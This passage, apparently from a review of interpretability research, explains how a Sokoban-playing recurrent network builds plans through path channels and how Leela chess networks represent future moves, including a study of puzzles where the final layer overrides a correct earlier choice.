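Edits to the agent's own direction rarely worked on these levels, succeeding 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% at best. This seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who found the agent easier to redirect than the boxes. A likely explanation is that the agent's planned path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, as Taufeeque and colleagues report in a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In the handcrafted levels, the agent had to choose between two routes before it reached any box, so its planned path mattered.

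A plan of this kind does not require a DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues also studied a ResNet, a deep network with no memory from one move to the next. A probe on all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the result for the DRC. The ResNet must compute its plan again on every move, so waiting does not improve the plan. The plan does improve from layer to layer, mostly in the early and middle layers. Their results for this network come from probes, which provide weaker evidence than interventions. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban ResNet.

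### Why the agent walks in circles

The DRC sometimes begins a level by walking in a small loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which started in the first five steps. They argue that the agent paces to give its network time to finish the plan, which would explain why training did not remove the loops even though the agent loses 0.1 points for each step.

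If so, the agent should pace when its plan is poor. On hard levels, the box-direction probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of loops, compared with 68% at similar points when the agent wasn't pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them, while the plan lengthened by 2.03 squares per step during loops and 1.37 outside them.

Thinking time should also be able to replace the loops. When the researchers held the agent still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another test, they made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had after the loop for 30 steps or more.

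They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents waited, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in loops stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training rewards delay, whether the agent waits or walks in loops.

Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the pacing deliberate, but the network does not seem to track it. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop had an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting yes. Training may simply have favoured behaviour that delays the first important push.

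Postponing that push matters because early mistakes often make a level unsolvable. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no time to think. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps began by pushing a box one square to the right and then blocked a second box while moving a third. With thinking steps, it moved the third box first and left room for the others.

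So an agent that can represent a plan 50 steps long may act short-sightedly in its first few moves, because it starts pushing boxes before the plan is finished. More thinking time doesn't always help. The benefit on medium levels began to decline slightly after 16 thinking steps, and on some levels the agent found a slower solution after waiting.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) from their 2024 study to find out how it plans.

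The network has three layers of 32 channels each, or 96 channels in total. Each channel contains one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59 carry parts of the plan, which they named path channels. In a box-right channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square. Once researchers know what the channels represent, they can read the plan without a probe.

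The network builds its routes using kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how a value on one square affects the squares nearby at the next update. The process works roughly as follows:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to the picture of the board put high values in the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** Plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments one square at a time. Some work forwards from the boxes and others work backwards from the targets. Another set lets a route turn a corner, but its weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight on while they can.
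3. **Stopping.** Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the channels, which keep the route from continuing through them. Similar signals stop it from running past a target.
4. **Pruning.** The same extension kernels carry negative values back along a blocked route. This erases its last few squares and lets an alternative grow.
5. **Choosing.** If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon eliminates the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all selection.
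6. **Acting.** Further channels copy the box's route to the squares from which the agent must push, find a way for the agent to get there and pick out its next move.

Suppose a box stands on the first of six squares in a row and the target is on the sixth, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. A simplified network builds this route from both ends, extending each fragment by one square per update. The first update marks squares 1 and 5, the second adds 2 and 4, and the third adds 3, which completes the route. Building from the box alone would take five updates. The real network has several channels for each direction in different layers, so it can extend a route by several squares in a single move.

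The kernels for rightward pushes shift values one square to the right, so they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. The network has therefore learned part of a world model through model-free training.

Some plans require two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. A single set of arrows could not represent both directions, so the network uses separate channels for moves within about 10 steps and for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away. After the first push, the later arrow moves from the long-term channel into the short-term one.

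### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step on a large board where the route growing backwards from the target hits a dead end. Normally, negative values from the wall travel back along the failed route, and a new branch then finds the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the failed route remained and the network planned a path through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels wherever an arrow weakened sharply next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the arrow 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes.

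To test the winner-takes-all step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes appeared at the first tick, but one soon eliminated the other. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes remained active.

They also measured how much the agent relies on the path channels by erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves and letting the network refill them from a single observation. This cut the share of medium levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also repeated the test on a random 37 of them, which still cut the share by 41.3%. Most of what the agent needs to remember between moves is therefore its plan.

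Setting the path channels directly also controlled boxes slightly more reliably than using the earlier probes, with a best-case success rate of 86.3% compared with 82.5%. For the agent's own path, the rate rose from 20.7% with the probes to 53.2%. The probes had apparently given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The mechanism also explains why the network fails on some larger boards. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final stage so that it could play on boards larger than those it had trained on. The network then solved some unfamiliar levels three to four times as large, but it failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board, including its outer walls, was bigger than 15 × 15. The later paper shows that the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain these values by 1.2 let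 the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25, but much larger increases made the plans unstable.

The original network might have learned an unusual method by chance, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random initial weights. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 box and agent path channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had extension kernels, and most showed clear suppression between competing directions. The automatic labelling is only a rough check, because its labels for the original network did not fully match the researchers' own.

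Their account is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes which route the agent chooses, even when the move should make no difference.

### Can AI researchers find the same plan?

In October 2026, Du and Chung checked this in a different way. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The research agents worked in Station, an environment where several language models run experiments, publish papers for one another and choose their own research directions. The research agents had no internet access and did not receive the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote.

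Before the experiment, Du and Chung divided that paper's main results into 11 findings. Over three runs, Station recovered 8.33 of them on average, or 75.8%. The agents did best at finding information in the network about future moves. They had more trouble using it to change behaviour, and they missed the bidirectional planning, in which routes grow from both boxes and targets.

The language models may have seen the original paper in training. But two other AI research systems recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings on the same question, and one of them used the same three kinds of model separately, so knowledge from training was probably not enough to produce Station's result. Du and Chung also used a language model to grade the reports. An author of the original paper graded a sample of six without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grades on 64 of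 66 judgements. The experiment adds some support for the claim that the network contains a plan, but little about how the network builds one.

### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues believe that the DRC searches, using a method that resembles a bidirectional search and extends many routes in parallel. They interpret the revised plans as signs that the network evaluates routes and rejects bad ones. Their definition of planning requires such evaluation.

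Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not meet their stricter definition of search. They saw plans change over time but found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values.

The researchers had looked for the values of different plans in the part of the network that estimates the total reward still to come. A probe on the whole board could recover this estimate almost perfectly, but it could do so by counting the squares the agent was going to visit, because each step reduces the reward by a fixed amount. Probes on individual squares did worse, and their readings did not seem to correspond to the values of different plans. The researchers also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm. The DRC did not reliably need more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions.

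Taufeeque and colleagues revised their earlier account after a later study of the weights. In the level with two equally good routes, they could see both routes at the same time, and they identified the mechanism that chose between them. They now compare the values in the path channels to Q-values, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network picks the strongest direction.

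The network seems to prefer whichever route first connects with enough strength. It doesn't score routes by length, even though the agent loses points for every step. The researchers showed this by starting it with two partly built routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the long one. When the long route needed three and the short one needed two, it chose the short one. The network usually chooses short routes because it normally builds every route from nothing, and short ones take less time to complete.

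This need not rule out search. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, explores all positions one step away, then all positions two steps away, and so on. It reaches the goal by the shortest route first, so it never has to compare the lengths of finished routes. The DRC similarly grows routes until one connects. It generates alternatives and discards those that hit walls, which is a basic form of evaluation. It does not strictly satisfy the 2024 definition, because it doesn't calculate the outcome of each plan and pick the best.

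Taufeeque and colleagues go further, arguing from the same evidence that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They also point out that its internal preferences differ slightly from its training reward, since the path channels ignore the penalty for each step. The race between routes clearly performs some optimisation. But calling it a learned goal requires accepting that the values in the path channels are a value function, and the researchers themselves say only that the values resemble one, with several differences.

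The known mechanism also does not explain some of the best evidence for evaluation. Negative values from a wall can show that a box cannot pass. In the corridor example, however, the box could enter the corridor, but it would then block the agent's way to other parts of the board. Nobody has yet traced how the network detects this. The network also does not detect every conflict. Bush and colleagues observed the agent correcting plans that sent two boxes to one target, but Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target indefinitely.

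## Does a chess network look ahead without running a search?

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that normally runs a tree search guided by a neural network. With the search switched off, the network still plays far better than most amateurs. Researchers have found that on difficult puzzles, the network represents a move it will make later and uses that information to choose its current move. They have not found a search procedure inside it.

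### A network trained to copy a search

Jenner and colleagues studied T82, a version of Leela's network. The Sokoban networks learned from rewards, but T82's developers trained it on the results of Monte Carlo tree search guided by an earlier Leela network. The search had explored many continuations of each position, and T82 learned to predict the moves the search favored from the position alone. Computing what a search would have found would help T82 make these predictions. If T82 looks ahead, it may have learned to do so by compressing that search, so it is weak evidence that a model-free agent would learn to look ahead from rewards.

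The researchers examined the policy network, which takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move. It is a transformer, like the networks used in language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of a sequence of words. For each square it keeps a list of 768 numbers, which it updates in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other. The network then scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

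The network runs once per position, and Jenner and colleagues adjusted it to ignore earlier positions. Any lookahead therefore has to happen within its 15 layers.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search adds to a chess network. In a tournament between chess programs, a T82 network had an Elo rating of 2292 when it chose moves from its policy alone and 2858 when it ran 400 search simulations per move. A player with that advantage should score about 96% of the points against its opponent. The policy alone solved 88.6% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.6% for the version with search, so the network can do much, but not all, of what search does without running one.

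### Choosing puzzles that reward foresight

In this research, a "move" means one player's turn. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next turn. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides.

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. A player who looked no further than Black's capture would see only a lost knight and reject White's first move.

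Many chess positions don't require this kind of thinking, so the researchers looked for ones that probably do. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move, and kept a puzzle if

- a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less,
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and
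- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. This selection makes any lookahead easier to detect, but the results cannot show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

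### Swapping activations between two boards

The main experiment used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that turns the winning move into a bad one.
2. Run the network on both positions and record the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
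4. Measure how much less the network now favours the winning move.

A large drop means that the decision depended on information in the numbers at that square. The choice of change matters because even a simple rule would detect an enemy pawn that could capture the piece on its target square. Jenner and colleagues therefore used changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but had little effect on the weak network.

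They measured each patch's effect as the drop in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In the knight puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, because the two boards differ only on that square. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook will land on the third move. In the late layers it was g6, the knight's target square, which the network uses directly to score the first move.

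The averages over all the puzzles followed the same order. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to about 37%.

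This shows that h4 matters, but not yet that the network treats it as the square of a future move. The rook on d4 could already move to h4, so a rule based only on the current position might also depend on that square.

### How the third move affects the first

More specific evidence comes from the attention heads. When Jenner and colleagues patched them one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the knight puzzle means from h4 to g6.

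The researchers then set this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers identified 78 heads whose weights match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, so the network could not use them to compute what the rook would attack from there. They did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, this reduced the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This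 is better evidence of lookahead than the patching results, because it concerns the consequences of a move not yet made.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the first move's target. It was right in 92% of puzzles not used in training, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and where the opponent's reply is fairly predictable. If several replies were equally good, no probe could reliably predict the third move.

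The effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, the connection from the third move to the first in head L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to lines of five and seven moves in the same network. Probes could still find the target squares of later moves, but less accurately for moves further ahead. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, but higher than with a random network. Patching the fifth move's target square also affected the choice of first move in most types of five-move puzzle.

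The size of the effect depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal when the third and fourth moves shared a square, as when the player sacrifices a second piece, but hardly mattered when the fourth and fifth moves shared one. Cruz found similar differences for the third move, and head L12H12 seemed to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred early or late in the line. L12H12 was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17 was more active in lines that did not.

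Cruz takes this as a sign that the network applies one general mechanism at several distances. That is plausible, but the mechanism could also be a template, such as "after a capture here, capture there", that the network applies repeatedly. A general search would work out the consequences of a move whether or not that move landed on the same square as the previous one.

When an opponent's move landed on a square of its own, patching that square never had a significant direct effect, although probes could find some information about these moves. This is puzzling because how good a plan is in a two-player game depends on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues, who saw the same thing for the second move, suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

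To test whether Leela represents alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 positions in which it split its probability about evenly between two first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. This suggests that Leela represents both lines and that each continuation supports its own first move.

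The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the moves. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the others, and the same result would appear even if the network evaluated the two moves separately. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Separate computations for rival moves

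*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. Single activations are hard to interpret because they often take part in several unrelated computations, so the researchers trained substitutes for the network's layers. These approximate the layers' output using thousands of simpler components, called features, of which only 30 are active on any square. One feature, for example, marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row.

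Removing features one at a time revealed which ones affected the probability of a given move. A comparison of the 100 most influential features for each of the two most likely moves in a position showed that, on average, only 7.05% of all the features in the two sets appeared in both. The overlap was 1.63% when the network gave one move a much higher probability than the other, and 8.39% when the probabilities were close.

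Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the rival move. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves, which fits Cruz's finding of alternative lines. But this result looks more like scoring several moves side by side than comparing their outcomes. The network may compare the moves only in its last step, when it converts the scores into probabilities.

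In the main case study, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers inserted the signal that an enemy rook defends h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The network's choice of move therefore depends partly on whether the opponent could recapture.

But removing White's own pawn from g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. A program that searched even one move ahead would find the checkmate with or without that pawn. So in this position, the network was relying on something less dependable than a search.

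Such failures are rare. BT4 solved 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one (counting only the winning player's moves). Its accuracy fell to 97.0% for checkmate in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. The network may look ahead only a limited distance, or it may rely on learned patterns that cover long combinations less well; either would explain the decline.

### Does stronger play use deeper layers?

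If stronger play comes from looking further ahead, it might need more steps of computation and so depend more on the later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested this with Maia-3, a chess network trained to imitate human players. One of its inputs is the rating of the player to imitate, so a researcher can change how well it plays without changing its weights.

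Litman removed each of the eight-layer network's 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and calculated the heads' average layer, giving more weight to those whose removal had a larger effect. One test used forks, in this case moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece.

This does not show that stronger play looks further ahead, because the computation also shifted to later layers for quiet moves and even for blunders. Litman then measured how much further the computation shifted for a puzzle's solution than for the best alternative move in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. Longer lines did not rely more on later layers. Maia-3 imitates human players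 and has never learned from a search, so the result may not apply to Leela.

### Could good heuristics explain the results?

A sceptic could explain the knight puzzle results without simulated moves. The network may have learned from many training positions that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4 and attack the king. To recognise this pattern, it would have to send information about h4 to g6, where it scores the knight move. This would produce much the same patching, attention and probe results.

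This would still count as lookahead, but not as planning in Bush and colleagues' sense. The experiment with the piece-movement heads is some evidence that the network goes further, since it seems to use information about what a piece would do from its future square. But nobody has isolated a general procedure in the chess network for extending a line of play, like the one Taufeeque and colleagues isolated for extending routes in Sokoban.

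Recognising a pattern can also work better than searching. In a chess fortress, the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, so searching a few more moves doesn't settle whether the defence will last. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by members of the Leela project, gives an example in which one of their newer networks finds the only drawing move in such a position and correctly evaluates the position as drawn. The paper also points out that Jenner and colleagues examined an older Leela network, so its limits may not apply to later ones.

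Adding layers seems to improve chess networks up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, but fell to 79.5% with 32. The initial improvement could come from each layer extending a line of play by one move, or from successive layers building up more complex patterns.

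### What happens in Chess960?

Chess960 keeps the ordinary rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. A network that plays much worse in this variant may depend on familiar patterns. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) write that the 270-million-parameter network built by Ruoss and colleagues has a rating of 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960.

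Ruoss and colleagues did not report this. In Chess960, they tested only their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters. Its Lichess rating against other programs was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary fast games. Lichess rates Chess960 separately, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the 515-point gap is large. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that Chess960 differs too much from what their networks had learned.

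Ruoss and colleagues trained these networks with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The networks learned to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search. The training data was 15.3 billion evaluated moves from 10 million human games. To play, a network predicts the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

In training, every position with a forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate would take. The networks therefore sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could have given checkmate in three moves but played a line that took five. This weakness comes from the training data, so we can infer little about Leela from it.

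Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data all positions with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens. The network completely solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with these unusual sets, so its tactical skill transferred well to kinds of positions it had not seen in training.

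The network did worse with more extreme changes. On invented boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's top move. In full games of Chess960, it was weaker than programs that search, although the gap was smaller in games against Lichess users.

Lomasov and colleagues also looked inside the 270-million-parameter network built by Ruoss and colleagues. They trained probes to recognise six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, in ordinary chess and then tested them on Chess960 positions. The accuracy of their best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They see this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But a probe trained on ordinary positions might fail on unusual ones even if the network still represents the concepts there. The concepts also describe the current position, not future moves.

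Poor play in Chess960 is only indirect evidence against lookahead. A player who looks ahead must still judge the position at the end of each line, and may misjudge an unfamiliar position even after predicting the moves correctly. Cruz suggests testing whether Leela's lookahead carries over to modified forms of chess. If the third move's square still stood out under patching in those games, memorised patterns would be a less likely explanation.

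## Can a network find the right move and still play another?

A network that looks ahead may still not play the move its lookahead favours. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a preferred move from every layer of T82, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In some puzzles that T82 got wrong, middle layers had favoured the solution. A heavily revised version published in autumn 2026, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that T82 finds the right move in these positions by looking ahead, and that a learned preference for cautious play then overrides that move.

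They call this preference a "safety prior", where "safe" describes a style of chess that protects one's own king, limits the opponent's threats and avoids sacrifices. The term is unrelated to safety properties, and a move that is safe in this sense can lose the game.

### Reading a move from a middle layer

The method comes from research on language models. A transformer's last step converts the final layer's activations into a score, or logit, for each possible output. In the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied that step to the activations of earlier layers and called this the logit lens. It works only if the layers store information in a common format, which is plausible because each layer adds to the previous layers' results instead of replacing them. In GPT-2, the intermediate guesses usually moved smoothly towards the final one. The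 post warns that the lens reveals only part of the information in the activations.

T82 needs a modified lens because it rescales its activations after every addition, so the output stage cannot use a middle layer's numbers directly. Sandmann and colleagues run the network normally up to the chosen layer. From the later layers, they keep only the rescaling and remove everything those layers would add, including the constants in the rescaling steps. The output stage then turns the result into move probabilities as usual. Keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

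*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives implausible predictions for some language models, and proposes training a translator for each layer. Sandmann and colleagues decided against translators because they learn to reproduce the final output, which would hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to study.

The moves read from later layers are better overall. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating rose from 609 for layer 0 to 1117 for layer 11, 1670 for layer 13 and 2268 for the full network, which ends with layer 14. The final layer therefore adds about 600 points, and any harm it does on particular puzzles is an exception.

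### Puzzles that the network forgets

Sandmann and colleagues started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They excluded checkmates in one and kept lines of at least three moves in which a much weaker network gave the first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%. They called a puzzle forgotten if

- the correct first move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output, and
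- the full network gave each of the player's later moves in the solution more than 50%.

The second condition makes it more likely that T82 understands the winning line, though the later moves can be easier to find once the first has been played. Using these rules, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they collected 23,601 similar puzzles that T82 solves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of them in only two moves.

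In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probabilities of this move, of a losing capture, and of the move that T82 finally ranks highest.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2 (loses) | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
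| Queen retreats to c8 (loses) | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

T82 also has a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the correct move as better.

In the original positions, the network's value output gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. To get the estimate for a move, someone has to make it on the board and run the network again, so the difference doesn't mean that one part of the network detects the win while another fails to use it.

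### The case for an override

The tests for lookahead still succeed on forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for activation patching, changing the activations at the third move's target square hurt the correct move more than 95% of the same changes at random squares did. A probe identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing the single weight in head L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first's had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the f1 puzzle, removing that weight cut the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

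Sandmann and colleagues then looked at which moves T82 plays instead. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and T82 replaces that move with a quiet one in 68.3%.

To find out whether this reflects a general change of taste between layers, they used the hand-written evaluation formulas in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program. These formulas score concepts such as king safety and threats. For each layer, the researchers calculated

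Δc = Σ p(m) × (change in concept c caused by move m)

where p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m and the sum covers all legal moves. If a layer gives 80% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to a move that reduces it by 30, its preference for king safety is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The later layers also play much better, so this shift alone doesn't show that they are too cautious.

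The last step is an intervention called steering. For each concept and layer, the researchers calculated which direction of change in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that concept, averaged over ordinary positions. They then changed the activations h at every square to

h′ = h + α · n · v

where v is this direction, with length 1, n is the average length of h at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the preference.

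The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. Sandmann and colleagues chose this setting using a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles. They then applied it to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out 53 that appeared in both sets. T82 solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

### Did training ask for the wrong move?

Leela's policy network learns to imitate a search, so it might choose the quiet move because the search would have chosen it. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Layer 13's probabilities were closer to the search's visit distribution than the final output's were in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

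Training would therefore have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up, but they almost certainly never did. The researchers suggest that T82 learned habits that work in most positions and also applied them in positions where they fail. This explanation fits the results, but the check would have come out the same even if the habit had nothing to do with caution.

The full Leela engine can usually correct the mistake. Its search chooses which move to explore next by adding a bonus to each move's estimated value, and the bonus is larger for moves to which the policy network assigns a higher probability. A low probability therefore delays the search from trying the correct move, but once it does, the value output usually rates the move as good. The researchers compared the normal engine with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13. The table shows how many forgotten puzzles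 each engine solved when allowed to examine a given number of positions.

| Positions searched | Normal engine | Engine using layer 13's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle, because with one position the engine plays the policy's first choice. On the puzzles that T82 normally solves, the engine using layer 13 solved 76.7% with one position and 98.6% with eight. So the final layer matters most when there is little or no search.

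### Could the middle layers be right by chance?

A puzzle can count as forgotten if just one of the 14 layers before the last ranks the correct move first. In ordinary positions, the correlation between a layer's ranking of moves and the final ranking is negative at first and stays low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, the corresponding correlation rises almost steadily with depth. Because the layers' rankings differ so much from the final one, some layers will rank the correct move first for a bad reason.

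The f1 puzzle shows how this can happen. The winning capture already ranks first at layer 0, long before head L12H12 can pass on information about later moves. The next three moves in that ranking are also queen captures, and all of them lose, so a crude preference for captures would explain the early success. Layer 12 is better evidence, because there the winning capture gains and the capture on h2 almost disappears, as one would expect if information about later moves had arrived.

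Sandmann and colleagues tested how often the answer depends on this information, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the patching test had detected lookahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. When they removed the single weight in L12H12, the correct move dropped from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing both that single weight and the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%.

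The information can take other routes, so these figures are lower bounds. They show that lookahead helps produce some of the forgotten answers, but not that it produces most of them. In 56% of all forgotten puzzles, layer 13 no longer ranked the correct move first, so the final layer cannot be the only cause of those failures.

The revised title's implication that T82 is overriding an algorithm is also debatable. The blog post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes that Jenner and colleagues' results show the network carrying out an algorithm or a form of reasoning. If T82 only recognises patterns that involve future squares, a forgotten puzzle is a case of one learned pattern outweighing another. The practical lesson would be much the same, since a researcher who found the outweighed pattern would still mispredict the network's move.

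### Does steering reveal the cause?

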